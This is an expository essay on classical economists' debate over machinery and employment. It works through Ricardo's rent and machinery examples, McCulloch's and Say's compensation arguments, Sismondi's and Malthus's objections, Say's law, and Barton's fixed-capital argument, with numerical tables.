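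Better ploughs, threshing machines and veterinary care save labour and capital instead. They do not raise the yield of an acre, so the same harvest requires as much land as before. Ricardo concluded that rent measured in corn would generally stay the same, while rent measured in money would fall because corn was cheaper. His example again has four portions of capital, now 50, 60, 70 and 80, which each produce the same amount. An improvement that saves 5 on each portion leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the corn rent stays the same.

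Critics attacked this example fiercely. The difficulty is that the improvement's effect on rent depends on when tenants pay it. Suppose each portion produces 100 quarters, with capital measured in corn. If rent is paid in advance, a tenant who needs a capital of only 50 can pay a rent of 30, bringing his outlay to 80, the same as on the worst portion. After the improvement he needs a capital of 45 and can still pay 30, for a total of 75. But if tenants pay after the harvest, the landlord also receives the profit on those 30 quarters, and rent rises from 37.5 quarters before the improvement to 40 after it. Gehrke, Kurz and Salvadori (2003), in *Ricardo on Agricultural Improvements*, argue that Ricardo was right in substance and that his only fault was to switch from rent paid after the harvest to rent paid before it. This seems fair, because the effect on rent is small and his broader contrast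 between the two kinds of improvement does not depend on it.

### Technical change and the wage frontier

Kurz argues that the classical economists had a sophisticated typology of technical change, in which different kinds of progress affect wages and profits differently. Drawing partly on Sraffa's unpublished papers, he represents them as shifts of the wage frontier, the trade-off between wages and the rate of profit. Ricardo's text supports his main point, but Ricardo made these distinctions in separate chapters, as he needed them, and did not collect them into a single scheme.

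In the corn model, the frontier comes from the worst plot in use. A worker there produces 1.2 quarters, which has to cover his wage and the profit on it, so

(1 + r) · w = 1.2

At a wage of 1 quarter, r is 20%. The improved rotation raises the right-hand side to 1.32, the move to a fourth plot lowers it to 1.1, and cheaper silk does not change it.

Suppose a new implement lets 90 men do the work of 100 on each of the three plots, with no change in yields. If we ignore the implement's cost for simplicity, a worker on the worst plot then produces 1.33 quarters, so the frontier moves almost exactly as far as it did with the better rotation. Rent stays at 40 quarters, profits rise to 90, and the labour share falls to 67.5%, within a percentage point of its level under the rotation.

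The better rotation keeps all 300 workers employed and adds 40 quarters of corn to the country's harvest, while the implement produces the same harvest as before with 30 fewer workers. In his chapter on rent, Ricardo assumed that workers released from poor land, and the capital that had employed them, would go on to produce other things that people wanted.

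## Will displaced workers be re-employed? Say, McCulloch and their critics

Many economists of Ricardo's time accepted that a machine can cost people their jobs, but they expected those people to find new ones, usually at higher real wages. Marx later called this the theory of compensation. Say and McCulloch were its best-known defenders, and Ricardo held it until 1821.

McCulloch came partly through Ricardo to the view that displaced workers would find new work. In an article of 1820 he wrote that investing in machines lowers wages at first and raises them only later and indirectly. Ishii (2018), in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, describes how Ricardo objected in a letter that March. If one man put up a steam engine because it was slightly cheaper than labour, and wages then fell, no other employer would have a reason to copy him. This limits the fall in wages but doesn't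 rule it out, because the fall is what deters other employers. In 1821 McCulloch published a much bolder argument in the *Edinburgh Review*, which combined several ways that displaced workers could be re-employed. He later expanded it in his textbook.

### Cheaper goods and larger sales

In the simplest case, the trade that adopts a machine sells so much more that it needs at least as many workers as before. Say gave the example of printing in *A Treatise on Political Economy*. He reckoned that one journeyman printer did the work of 200 copyists, so the press at first put 199 of every 200 copyists out of work. But printed books were cheap and easy to read, and before long there were more printers than there had ever been copyists. Counting typefounders, paper-makers, bookbinders and booksellers, Say guessed that books employed 100 times as many people as before.

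Ricardo chose a less favourable case to explain what he had believed before 1821. New machinery allows the same number of workers to make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many. Suppose 100 workers used to make 10,000 pairs a year, which sold for 4 shillings a pair, or £2,000 in total. Now 50 workers can make the 20,000 pairs that people will buy, and the other 50 must leave the trade.

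The result depends on how strongly sales respond to price. Economists now measure this by the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. Let output per worker rise a times, and let competition bring the price down in step with cost, to 1/a of its old level. If e is constant, sales rise by a factor of aᵉ. Each worker makes a times as much, so employment in the trade changes by a factor of

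aᵉ / a = a^(e − 1)

In Ricardo's example, a is 4 and e is 0.5, which gives one half. The table shows other cases, with sales and employment both starting at 100.

| Elasticity (e) | Sales when a = 4 | Workers when a = 4 | Workers when a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 50 | 32 |
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 800 | 200 | 316 |

The trade keeps all its workers only if the elasticity of demand is at least 1. McCulloch, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (second edition, 1830), thought that demand for goods in general use was nearly always this elastic. Most people in every country live by their labour and can afford few comforts, so he expected a lower price to bring in a great many new buyers. He argued that an improvement that cut the price of cottons by nine-tenths would not throw nine-tenths of the workers out, because every earlier invention in the cotton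 trade had ended by employing more people.

Senior's *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* reports that the amount of cotton cloth made for British customers rose from 227 million yards a year in 1816–1820 to 400 million in 1824–1828, as the power loom spread. This was an increase of about three-quarters, so employment in making this cloth rose only if output per worker rose by less than that.

The price may also fall less than the formula assumes. If yarn makes up half the cost of a 4-shilling pair of stockings and its price does not change, a fourfold gain in knitting productivity lowers the price only to 2s. 6d. At an elasticity of 0.5, sales then rise by about a quarter, and the trade needs only 32 of its 100 knitters. Elasticity may also decline as people get enough of a product. McCulloch remarked that middle- and upper-class buyers who are already well supplied do not buy much more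 when the price falls.

### What buyers do with the money they save

McCulloch did not think that workers' prospects depended on larger sales in their own trade. If cottons fell to a tenth of their price and people bought no more of them, one pound would buy what ten had bought before, and buyers would spend the other nine on something else. Ricardo had reasoned the same way about stockings. He quoted Smith's remark that the stomach limits the desire for food, while the desire for dress, furniture and other conveniences seems to have no limit.

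The stocking figures show why this argument is so attractive. Buyers used to spend £2,000 on stockings and now spend £1,000. The trade used to employ one worker for every £20 of sales, so if other trades do the same, the £1,000 that buyers have saved will employ exactly the 50 workers who have left. The match would hold with other figures too, because spending on stockings is price times quantity, which changes by a factor of (1/a) × aᵉ, the same as employment.

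The money buyers save on cheaper stockings will re-employ all the displaced workers only if the buyers spend it, or lend it to someone who will, and the new purchases require as much labour as the old ones. If the new purchases employ one worker for every £40, a saving of £1,000 will employ only 25 of the 50 displaced workers. If the stocking maker has a secret process and keeps the price up, the saving goes to him rather than to his customers, though Say thought that no such secret lasts long.

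Re-employment faces a further difficulty if wages are advanced out of capital. A customer with a pound to spare may want a hat, but a hatter needs capital to hire people before making more hats.

### The capital that used to employ them

Ricardo first argued that the capital needed to re-employ displaced workers already existed. A stocking-maker who discharged half his men still had the money for their wages, and it was in his interest to use it. He might have to make something other than stockings, but he could hire as many people as before.

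Ricardo worked out this argument most fully in *Notes on Malthus*, his reply to Malthus's *Principles of Political Economy* (1820). He finished the notes that November but never published them. In them he imagines three masters who each employ ten men, one making shoes, another stockings and the third cloth. Each master discovers a way of making the same quantity with five men. Since he can still pay ten, he will employ the other five to make hats, wine, beer, furniture or whatever else he wants. In terms of the wages fund, F and N are both unchanged, so the wage is too, but it buys more because goods are cheaper.

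Malthus objected that capital usually loses value when its owner moves it from one trade to another. If a manufacturer has £20,000 in cotton and half of it consists of machines that are useless for anything else, he can take only £10,000 with him. Ricardo replied that the manufacturer had employed only as many people as his other £10,000 could support, and could employ the same number in his new business. In his view, the manufacturer would lose the profit on his machines, but the workers would lose nothing. McCulloch made the same point by arguing that a capitalist with a hundred steam engines and £50,000 of circulating capital has the same demand for labour as one with the £50,000 and no engines.

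This is a good answer to Malthus, but the example of the three masters assumes that their discovery costs them nothing. If each master had to spend the wages of five men on a machine, he would have nothing left to pay them for other work. Meacci, in *The Machinery Question*, attributes the difference between Ricardo's earlier and later conclusions to this assumption. In his account, Ricardo first considered machines that were already built and then, in 1821, machines that still had to be built.

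Say and McCulloch both assumed that a machine would not reduce a country's output. Say thought it would be absurd to adopt one that did. McCulloch argued that capitalists buy machines only to supply the existing demand more cheaply, and he protested to Ricardo in June 1821 when the new edition of the *Principles* contradicted this.

### Building the machines

People can also find work making the machines. Say wrote that when a city lays pipes to replace its water-carriers, it has to employ carpenters, masons, smiths and paviours. However, the water-carriers are unlikely to be the people hired, and most of the work ends once the pipes are in the ground.

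The Genevan historian and economist Jean-Charles-Léonard Simonde de Sismondi (1773–1842) doubted that such work, or the money buyers saved, would be enough to re-employ the displaced workers. In *Nouveaux principes d'économie politique* (1819), he imagined a machine that made cottons only 5% cheaper but replaced every spinner and weaver in England. The saving to buyers would barely provide work for one in twenty of those workers.

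McCulloch replied that Sismondi had forgotten to say how anyone obtained the machines. In his example, £20,000 spent on machinery that wears out in a year produces as much cloth as £21,000 spent on wages. Twenty out of every twenty-one workers will then make machines, and the last will make whatever buyers want with the money they save on cloth, so nobody is idle.

McCulloch's argument is much weaker for machines that last longer than a year, as most do. He supposed that the £20,000 machine lasted ten years and that profits were 10%. Its owner would need £2,000 a year in profit and £1,254 to put towards a replacement, so the cloth would sell for £3,254 instead of £22,000. Buyers would save about six-sevenths of the price, which he thought was enough to employ six-sevenths of the displaced workers elsewhere. The owner's replacement fund, he argued, would also employ more and more people as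 it grew, until the demand for labour had "very nearly doubled".

The price has now fallen by about 85%, compared with 5% in Sismondi's case. At the same rate of profit, a machine that lasted ten years and whose cloth still sold for £22,000 would cost about £135,000, or more than six years' wages for the workers it replaced. McCulloch did not consider where that much capital would come from. He also seems to have counted some jobs twice. A hatter pays his men out of capital and recovers it by selling the hats, so his capital and his customers' money support the same workers. Ishii notes that Mazane found similar double counting in another of McCulloch's calculations.

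Machine-making is generally unlikely to employ everyone whom the machines displace, because an employer has little reason to buy a machine that takes as much labour to build and maintain as it saves. Machine-making can make up for all the lost jobs only while the country is adding to its stock of machines fast enough.

### Saving and new capital

Saving is the remaining route back to work. The first manufacturers to use a machine make unusually high profits, and some of them invest the money. Once competition lowers the price of the goods, their customers can save more instead. McCulloch thought that many middle- and upper-class buyers would save part of what they no longer spent on cottons, and that the resulting capital might be as beneficial as the cheaper goods. Liberty Matters' *Ricardo, Malthus, and Mill* quotes the historian Samuel Hollander, who says Ricardo relied partly on new capital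 of this kind and partly on a larger demand for servants to re-employ displaced workers.

New capital helps workers only as far as its owners spend it on wages. McCulloch observed in 1820 that when wages rise, a master has an "instant inducement" to use machinery instead of workmen. If so, the recovery in wages may lead savers to put their money into more machines.

Re-employment may also take a long time. In the earlier corn example, farmers moved 200 of the 1,000 quarters in the wages fund into a machine. If the machine lets them save another 20 quarters a year, and they add all of it to the fund, they will need ten years to restore the fund. Under Ricardo's theory of profit, some machines should also lead to less saving than others, because only those that lower the price of what workers buy can raise the general rate of profit for long.

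### The objection from demand

Sismondi thought that unemployment would also make goods harder to sell. Workers who lose their wages stop buying, so employers who have just increased their output find fewer customers. These employers then discharge more workers, and markets fill with unsold goods of every kind, which economists called a general glut. A general glut seemed a real danger in the depression after the Napoleonic Wars, when, Sismondi wrote, some people blamed the distress on producing too much and others on producing too little.

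Sismondi did not think the rich could make up for the customers that industry had lost. Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), quotes his example of 1,000 farmers and 1,000 manufacturers, each employing 100 workers. If output doubles while wages stay the same, each master has to consume as much of the extra output as 100 workers. Sismondi conceded that a rich man might consume that much in lace and ribbons, but not in wine, sugar and spices.

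The example depends on workers receiving none of the additional output, an assumption Sismondi believed experience had confirmed. He blamed the unjust distribution of what machines produced, not the machines themselves, in a passage that Hobson quotes in *Functional socialism*. A worker who was his own master and could do twelve hours' work in two with a machine would stop after two hours unless he wanted more goods.

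Malthus was more cautious. He agreed that machines usually widen the market and saw little reason to fear lasting harm from them in most countries at the time, but he thought the benefit depended on that wider market. In the year to 5 January 1818, Britain exported more than £29 million worth of cottons, woollens and hardware and obtained tea, sugar, coffee, tobacco and wine in return. Malthus argued that without these exports the same machines would have left Manchester, Glasgow and Leeds comparatively poor and thinly populated.

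He then imagined that Britain could make all its goods with a third of the labour but could not export more than before. He feared that people would lose the incentive to work. A peasant who would work longer for tea or tobacco might prefer idleness to a new coat, and a merchant who worked to serve his guests claret and champagne might not bother to work for plainer goods.

Ricardo found Malthus's argument inconsistent because it began with labourers who could not find work and ended with labourers who were too comfortable to want it. He wrote that if machinery would bring only these sufferings, he did not care how soon they began. A merchant tired of business could retire and lend his capital to someone more ambitious. Ricardo also thought that Malthus had misunderstood how trade benefits a country. If cotton exports stopped, the capital would find other uses at the same rate of profit,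 but the country would suffer because its income would buy fewer things.

Ricardo was right that idleness by choice is not the same as unemployment. But he did not fully answer Malthus's other worry, that cheap goods might lead people to save more instead of spending more. McCulloch expected that saving to create jobs, while Malthus feared it would leave producers without customers.

### Say's law

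The compensation theorists' general answer to Sismondi and Malthus was the principle now known as Say's law, or in Ricardo's words, that "demand depends only on supply". Whatever a product sells for becomes somebody's income, as wages, profits or rent. Selling £100 worth of cloth therefore provides £100 of income, enough to buy £100 worth of goods. Across all products, a country always has enough income to buy everything it makes. Income that people save is also spent, because they lend it to others who use it to pay wages and buy materials.

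A single good can still be overproduced. An article in the *Edinburgh Review* of October 1819, which Luxemburg attributed to McCulloch and historians now credit to Torrens, illustrated this with 1,000 farmers and 1,000 manufacturers who exchange their surplus food and clothing. If 1,000 new capitalists all take up farming, nobody makes the extra clothing to exchange for their food, so there is a glut of food. If half of them become manufacturers instead, they can all sell what they make. McCulloch argued similarly that a cotton-maker who cannot buy silk because the silk-makers already have enough cotton should have made broadcloth. He compared blaming gluts on a shortage of money to a whist-player blaming his losses on a shortage of counters.

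Say was so eager to answer Malthus that he replied, in five letters, without waiting for a French translation of Malthus's book. Say's law had more than one author. McCulloch credited Say with the first full statement of it but found the idea in several earlier writers. The historian Mark Blaug attributes the phrase "supply creates its own demand" to John Maynard Keynes, writing in the twentieth century.

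Sismondi replied in 1820 with the example of the Leipzig book fair. Each bookseller arrives with about 200 dozen copies of four or five titles and exchanges them for 200 dozen copies of many different ones. The booksellers have exchanged supply for supply, as Say's law requires, but no reader has yet bought a book. Sismondi also did not think that producers could easily change trades. He argued that new harvests from the Black Sea and Egypt were ruining Italian farmers, and that nobody could seriously advise the Tartars of the Crimea to take up manufacturing.

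The book fair is not a complete answer, because the printers, paper-makers and authors have also received incomes and can spend them. Luxemburg, a Marxist who thought that Sismondi had won the argument despite his muddles, had a better objection. Someone who sells for money, unlike someone who barters, can wait until next year to buy, so goods may remain unsold in the meantime even though their makers have earned enough to pay for them. McCulloch simply asserted that people immediately spend or lend what they receive.

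A more important limitation for displaced workers is that Say's law is about goods. It implies that a country will sell whatever it produces, but not that it will employ everyone who wants to work. Ishii points out that Ricardo's later argument is compatible with the law, because in that argument output and demand fall by the same amount. McCulloch missed this at first. When he read the chapter "On Machinery", he accused Ricardo of adopting Malthus's and Sismondi's views on gluts, and he had to apologise a fortnight later.

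Say himself made a related mistake. He supposed that machines replaced human labour altogether, and concluded that population would not fall because the total product would be the same. There would be enough food for everyone, but people who had lived on wages would have nothing to exchange for it unless the owners of the machines chose to support them or the state made the owners do so.

### How long the move takes

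Neither side said much about how long displaced workers would have to wait for new work, although Smith had thought that few workers could last a month without employment. McCulloch wrote that the demand for labour would be as great as before once people had had time to change trades. He did not expect this to be difficult, since a cotton weaver could easily learn to weave wool or linen, and a man who made carts or ploughs could soon learn to build threshing machines. But the weaver's new trade is so similar to his old one that the same kind of machine may displace him again.

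Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical computers, agreed with McCulloch that machines almost always increase the demand for labour in the end. But in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), he observed that the new work often requires more skill at first, and that the people who lost the old work are not always qualified for it. He expected considerable suffering in the meantime.

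Say's best reassurance was that manufacturers build new machines slowly and adopt them even more slowly. The stocking example shows roughly how slow adoption would have to be. If 3% of stocking workers retire or die each year and the masters hire no replacements, the workforce halves in about 23 years. The masters then don't have to dismiss anyone if output per worker takes 23 years to quadruple. If it takes five years, only 14 of the original 100 workers have left by then, and the masters have to discharge another 36. Even in the slower case, the young people who would have entered the trade must find other work.

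McCulloch's own evidence suggests that adjustment could take decades. After a slave uprising destroyed the sugar trade of Saint-Domingue in the 1790s, high prices led planters elsewhere to expand. Jamaica's exports rose from 83,000 to 143,000 hogsheads a year. By 1806 the price had fallen from 66 to 34 shillings a hundredweight, and the planters were selling at a loss. Writing in 1830, McCulloch said that they had been in difficulties ever since, except for short intervals. He partly blamed the government, which had propped up demand by having distillers use sugar in place of barley. Still, even with property and credit, the planters had not moved enough of their capital into other businesses in more than twenty years.

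McCulloch concluded that governments should refuse relief to people caught in a glut, except in cases of extreme necessity, because the prospect of relief encouraged merchants and manufacturers to speculate. This reasoning did not apply to a hand spinner who lost her work to a machine, since she had not speculated. Say was more willing to have the state intervene, and he saw an advantage in the slow spread of machinery because it gave the authorities time to provide a remedy.

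## Ricardo's 1821 chapter "On Machinery"

Until 1821, Ricardo argued that workers who lost their jobs to a machine would find new ones because the capital that had paid their wages still existed. In "On Machinery" he described a case in which their employer turns much of that capital into the machine. The employer's profit is as high as before, but he can hire fewer than half as many people. John Barton had made part of this argument four years earlier.

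### Barton on fixed and circulating capital

Barton helped set up a savings bank and a mechanics' institution in Chichester and lectured there for many years, according to the encyclopedia article *Barton, John*. In June 1817, soon after the first edition of Ricardo's *Principles*, he published the pamphlet *Observations on the Circumstances Which Influence the Condition of the Labouring Classes of Society*.

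Barton denied that the demand for labour grows in step with a country's wealth. Only circulating capital pays wages year after year, and he thought fixed capital takes up a growing share of the total as a country develops. In a comparison Marx quotes in *Theories of Surplus Value*, Barton guessed that a piece of British muslin took at least a hundred, and perhaps a thousand, times as much fixed capital as a similar Indian piece, and less circulating capital in the same proportion. He could imagine an industrious country putting all its yearly savings into fixed capital, in which case the demand for labour would not grow.

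The point is easy to put in symbols. If S is what a country saves in a year and M is what it spends on new machines, then

change in the wages fund = S − M

Suppose a country has £50 million in fixed capital and a wages fund of £50 million. It saves £5 million, spends £4 million of this on machines, and adds the other £1 million to the wages fund. Its total capital has grown by 5% but its wages fund by only 2%, so if the number of workers grows by 3%, the average wage falls. Smith would have expected wages to be high in a country whose capital was growing so fast.

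Barton accepted that building a machine employs as many people as spending the same sum directly on wages. But he wrote that once the machine is finished, it "ceases to affect the demand for labour". Marx objected that machines wear out, so people must keep making new ones.

### Ricardo's letter of May 1817

A few weeks before the pamphlet appeared, Barton wrote privately to Ricardo to dispute his theory of profits. He imagined a manufacturer with £1,000 to invest, who could either hire workmen to make £1,100 worth of cloth in a year or build a steam engine that would add only £100 worth. The manufacturer earns 10% either way, but Barton concluded that fixed capital adds much less than circulating capital to the supply of goods.

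Ricardo's reply of 20 May is in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo* (1951). He accepted that capital invested in machines and buildings gives "less permanent employment to labour" and so less encouragement to population. But he denied that the country would be any poorer. Somebody has to produce the £1,000 worth of food and necessaries that the workmen consume, so ten-elevenths of the labour that the new capital hires goes, in effect, to feeding the labourers. The clear gain to the country is £100 in both cases.

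He added that Barton's example could not occur, because no new machinery entirely replaces human labour. Somebody has to regulate a steam engine, dig the coal for it and repair it every year. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, quote this remark and treat the letter as a rejection of Barton's argument, but Ricardo had conceded most of what Barton said about employment. His steam-engine case also used the arithmetic of his later chapter, with the country producing £1,000 less and keeping the same net income. In the letter, however, the £1,000 was new capital, so nobody lost a job. Ricardo did not consider an employer who took the £1,000 from the wages he was already paying.

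### The £20,000 example

In his 1821 chapter, Ricardo imagines a capitalist who is both a farmer and a manufacturer of necessaries, and so produces everything his workers buy. He has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. Each year his men replace the £13,000 worth of food and necessaries they have consumed and produce another £2,000 worth, which is his profit, a 10% return on the £20,000.

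One year he has half the men build a machine. The table follows his accounts, with the number of men added, assuming each earns £20 a year.

| | Ordinary year | Machine year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capital at the start | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Men employed | 650 | 650 | 275 |
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machinery produced | 0 | £7,500 | 0 |
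| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Necessaries left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

As in the earlier corn example, the wages fund shrinks only once the machine is built. In the year they build it, the 650 men still produce £15,000 worth of goods, but half of that value is the machine, which workers cannot consume. The owner takes his usual £2,000 out of the £7,500 worth of necessaries, leaving only £5,500 to pay wages the next year. The wages fund therefore shrinks by 58%, and 375 of the 650 men lose their work. In the equation above, S is zero and M is £7,500.

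The owner still has £20,000 in capital, now divided into £14,500 fixed and £5,500 circulating. With the machine, 275 men produce £7,500 worth of necessaries a year, enough to replace their wages and leave him £2,000 in profit. Gross produce has fallen by half, but net produce is unchanged. Ricardo asked what it could matter to the capitalist whether his gross income was £3,000, £10,000 or £15,000, if his net income was no smaller. He had made the same point in 1817 about a capitalist with £20,000 who did not care how many men he employed, but he had not applied it to machines.

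For Ricardo, an owner builds a machine for the extra profit that its first users make before competition lowers the price. The figures do not show this motive because they describe the position afterwards, when the owner's profit is back to £2,000 but buys more than it did before.

Cheaper goods help the workers too, but Ricardo's figures don't show this because they measure the value of goods, not their quantity. If necessaries became a quarter cheaper, £7,500 would represent two-thirds of the old quantity instead of half. The £5,500 left for wages would keep about 367 men at their old standard of living, not 275. Prices would have to fall by 58% for that sum to keep all 650.

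Ricardo deducted the cost of repairs but did not mention replacing the machine, so his example slightly overstates the loss of work. If such machines last ten years and owners replace a tenth of them each year, building the replacements will employ about 33 men for each machine in use, less than a tenth of the 375 who lost their jobs. Marx's objection to Barton is therefore correct, but it makes little difference in this example.

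Ricardo called his example the simplest he could choose, and he claimed to have shown only that a machine may reduce gross produce. Later economists used better analytical methods to examine whether a profitable machine can do so once wages and prices have adjusted.

### The clothier and the farmers

Few owners make everything their workers consume, so Ricardo also applied the argument to a clothier. The clothier buys a machine, dismisses many of his men and makes less cloth. One might object that his customers still want as much cloth as before and will pay somebody else to make it.

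Ricardo replied that farmers grow corn to exchange it for cloth, and the clothier accepts the corn because he has workmen to feed. If he employs fewer workmen, he wants less corn, so the farmers can no longer get cloth by growing it. They must either move some of their capital into making cloth or lend it to somebody who will. The country then produces less corn and employs fewer people, without any goods going unsold.

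Marx called the example absurd and declined to discuss it. The example does answer the objection, but Ricardo could have been clearer about how many jobs were at stake. Farmers who take up cloth-making still spend their circulating capital on wages. The jobs lost are those the clothier used to pay for with the capital now in his machine.

### What Ricardo concluded

Ricardo numbered his conclusions:

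1. A useful machine always increases a country's net produce, although after a short time it does not increase the value of that produce.
2. Net produce can rise while gross produce falls, and a rise in net produce is always enough to make owners adopt a machine.
3. When labourers think that machinery is frequently harmful to them, their opinion does not rest on prejudice or error but is "conformable to the correct principles of political economy".
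4. If a machine increases net produce so much that gross produce does not fall, every class will be better off.

Sraffa thought the statement about the labourers' opinion must have shocked Ricardo's friends even more than the change of principle. Ricardo did not change his opinion that machinery benefits landlords and capitalists.

Ricardo's claim that everyone gains if gross produce does not fall is too optimistic. Marx objected that employment can fall even when gross produce stays the same or rises, because the owners may consume what they used to pay in wages. The £20,000 example supports his objection. Suppose the machine halves the price of necessaries, so that £7,500 buys as much as £15,000 did and the quantity of gross produce is unchanged. The £5,500 for wages then buys what £11,000 used to buy, enough for 550 men, while the owner's £2,000 buys twice as much as before. A hundred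 men are still out of work unless the owner spends some of his gain on employing them.

Ricardo expected owners with a larger net produce to hire more servants and save more, and he thought workers would also gain from lower prices. In an earlier passage he gave a much stricter condition for re-employing everyone, which was that the net produce alone should contain as much food and necessaries as the whole gross produce had before. In his example, the owner's income would have to buy seven and a half times as much as it did before, and few machines could increase it that much.

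Marx also pointed out that Ricardo contradicted his own theory of profit. Ricardo wrote that the capitalist would gain from cheaper goods, not from higher profits. But by his usual reasoning, cheaper necessaries lower money wages and so raise profits.

### Servants, soldiers and horses

Since workers' prospects depended partly on how the rich spent their money, Ricardo asked which kind of spending helped them most. A landlord with £10,000 a year can buy fine clothes, furniture and carriages, or food and ordinary clothing of the same value. Roughly the same number of people work to produce either. The luxuries create no further employment, but the food and ordinary clothing can support servants. If a servant costs £25 a year, the landlord can keep 400 of them, and all 400 add to the demand for labour. Ricardo concluded that labourers should want the rich to live like ancient barons, with crowds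 of retainers.

War has a similar effect when taxes pay for it. A man who pays £500 in tax goes without some wine, books and furniture, and the government uses the money to maintain soldiers and sailors. When peace comes, he goes back to buying these goods, and the discharged men compete with other workers for jobs and drive wages down.

The reasoning is consistent, but domestic service is a poor remedy for a displaced weaver or farm labourer. Marx remarked sarcastically that turning much of the working class into servants was a fine result for machinery. The number of servants' jobs also depends on the tastes of employers, who may prefer to spend their money on carriages.

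The case of horses raises a more serious difficulty for Ricardo's theory. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that if he gives the food of fifty of them to horses, he will get a larger harvest, even after allowing for interest on the price of the horses. He makes the change, and fifty men lose their jobs. Ricardo gave no figures for the harvest, but suppose that each man eats 10 quarters of corn a year and the hundred men produce 1,200 quarters. With fifty men and the horses, the farm produces 1,300.

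| | Hundred men | Fifty men and horses |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest (quarters) | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| Food for men | 1,000 | 500 |
| Food for horses | 0 | 500 |
| Left for the farmer | 200 | 300 |

Both the harvest and the farmer's surplus have grown by 100 quarters, yet the demand for labour has fallen by half. Even if the farmer spent all of the extra 100 quarters on wages, he could rehire only ten of the fifty men.

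Earlier in the chapter, Ricardo wrote that the power to employ labour always depends on gross produce. His example of the horses contradicts this, because workers depend on the part of the produce that employers set aside for them, which can shrink while the total grows. Ricardo introduced the horses as an additional case, but his main example is a special case of the same problem, in which the workers' part and gross produce both fall.

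Ricardo thought the displaced men could not return to farming, though they might find work in manufactures or as servants if the produce of the land increased enough. Marx asked why they could not farm more land. Ricardo's theory of rent suggests an answer, though he did not give it in this chapter: the next land to be farmed would be worse and might not produce enough to cover their wages.

### Why he would not discourage machinery

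Ricardo hoped that nobody would conclude from his argument that machinery was bad. He had imagined a sudden discovery that everybody adopts at once. In reality, he wrote, inventions come gradually and mostly influence how people invest new savings instead of drawing capital away from its existing use. Investment in machinery therefore seldom exceeds new savings, so the wages fund usually keeps growing, but more slowly than capital as a whole.

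That brought him close to Barton, whom he quoted in a footnote. But he still could not accept that a country's capital might grow without any increase in the demand for labour. He thought one could say at most that demand would grow in a "diminishing ratio" to capital. This concession is significant because it means wages can fall even when no employer has dismissed anyone to make room for a machine. In the invented country above, they fall because the wages fund grows by 2% while the number of workers grows by 3%.

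Ricardo explained the diminishing ratio by the price of food, which rises as population grows and forces money wages up. The price of a machine does not rise with wages, because in his theory the machine-maker pays for higher wages out of his profit. If a machine costs £150 a year in interest and repairs and does the work of seven men, an employer will keep the men while they earn £20 each, or £140 in total, but buy the machine when their wages reach £22, or £154 in total. Ricardo wrote that "machinery and labour are in constant competition" and that employers often cannot use machinery until wages rise.

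High wages thus give employers a reason to replace workers with machines. Marx drew the harsher conclusion that machines are a means of keeping wages from rising. In the example, employers will not pay the seven men much more than £21 each while the machine is available.

Ricardo thought that there was less temptation to use machinery in America than in England because food was so easy to produce in America. Marx answered in the 1860s that no country used more machinery than America, and he copied out a newspaper's account of the American machines at the London exhibition of 1862, which included a cow-milker, a clothes-wringer and a machine that made 300 paper bags a minute. He attributed their use to the scarcity of labour. This undermines Ricardo's remark about food but supports his larger point that expensive labour encourages the use of machinery, because scarcity raises wages. Smith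 had reported in 1776 that American wages were high although food was cheap, so Ricardo had reason to doubt that the price of food was a good guide to wages.

He also expected new savings to make up for what workers had lost. When goods become cheaper, an owner can live as he did before and save the difference every year. Ricardo thought these savings would soon create a fund larger than the gross revenue the machine had destroyed.

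How soon the owner can employ all the men again depends on how much cheaper the goods are and what he does with his savings. If prices in the £20,000 example fall by a quarter, he can buy his usual goods for £1,500 and save £500 a year. Employing all 650 men at their old standard of living now costs £9,750, which is £4,250 more than he has. Saving £500 a year, he will need eight and a half years, or about seven if he also saves the 10% profit on each addition to his capital. If he puts half the savings into more machines, he will need seventeen years, not counting that profit.

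Ricardo's last argument against discouraging machinery was that owners would move their capital abroad, where it could earn more. A machine at home needs some people to build and work it, so the demand for labour merely grows more slowly, but capital that goes abroad employs nobody at home. A country that refused machinery while others used it would also trade on bad terms. It might have to exchange goods that took two days' labour to make for foreign goods that took only one.

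This is a strong argument against one country restraining machinery on its own. It shows only that displaced workers would lose more without machinery, not that they gain from it, and it would not apply if all countries restrained machinery together. Ricardo does not propose in the chapter any compensation for the people who lose their work.

### Why he changed his mind

Ricardo said only that he had reflected further and found a mistake. He had supposed that whenever a society's net income increased, its gross income increased too. Historians have looked for the cause of his change of mind in Barton's pamphlet, the distress of the hand-loom weavers and the development of Ricardo's own theory.

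Ricardo's letters and speeches show that he changed his mind late. In 1815 he had written that nobody any longer questioned that better machinery tended to raise real wages. In 1819 he told the House of Commons, in a debate on the reformer Robert Owen's plan for the poor, that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. When McCulloch reviewed Barton's pamphlet favourably in January 1820, Ricardo wrote to him to disagree, saying that machinery was the effect of a rise in wages and never the cause of a fall. In his introduction to the *Principles*, Sraffa judges that Ricardo had apparently not changed his views by 29 November 1820. But on 12 March 1821 Malthus told Sismondi that Ricardo had changed them.

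Barton is the only author whom Ricardo cites for the new view, and many historians have noticed how similar their reasoning is. Acemoglu and Johnson doubt that Barton persuaded him, on the grounds that Ricardo had considered and rejected the argument in 1817. Ricardo's letter of May 1817 is weak evidence for this, since he wrote it before Barton's pamphlet appeared and granted in it that fixed capital employs fewer people. His disagreement with McCulloch in 1820 is a better reason for doubt, because if reading Barton had been enough to convert him, it should have done so by then.

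Acemoglu and Johnson think that events more likely changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. By their account, the real wages of hand-loom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820 as power looms spread. The weavers' protests peaked in 1818 and 1819, and in August 1819 the authorities forcibly broke up a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Ricardo entered Parliament that year and served on a committee on the Poor Laws, where he could learn about the distress at first hand. Machine spinning had created work for weavers, which may explain why he had earlier been so confident about machinery.

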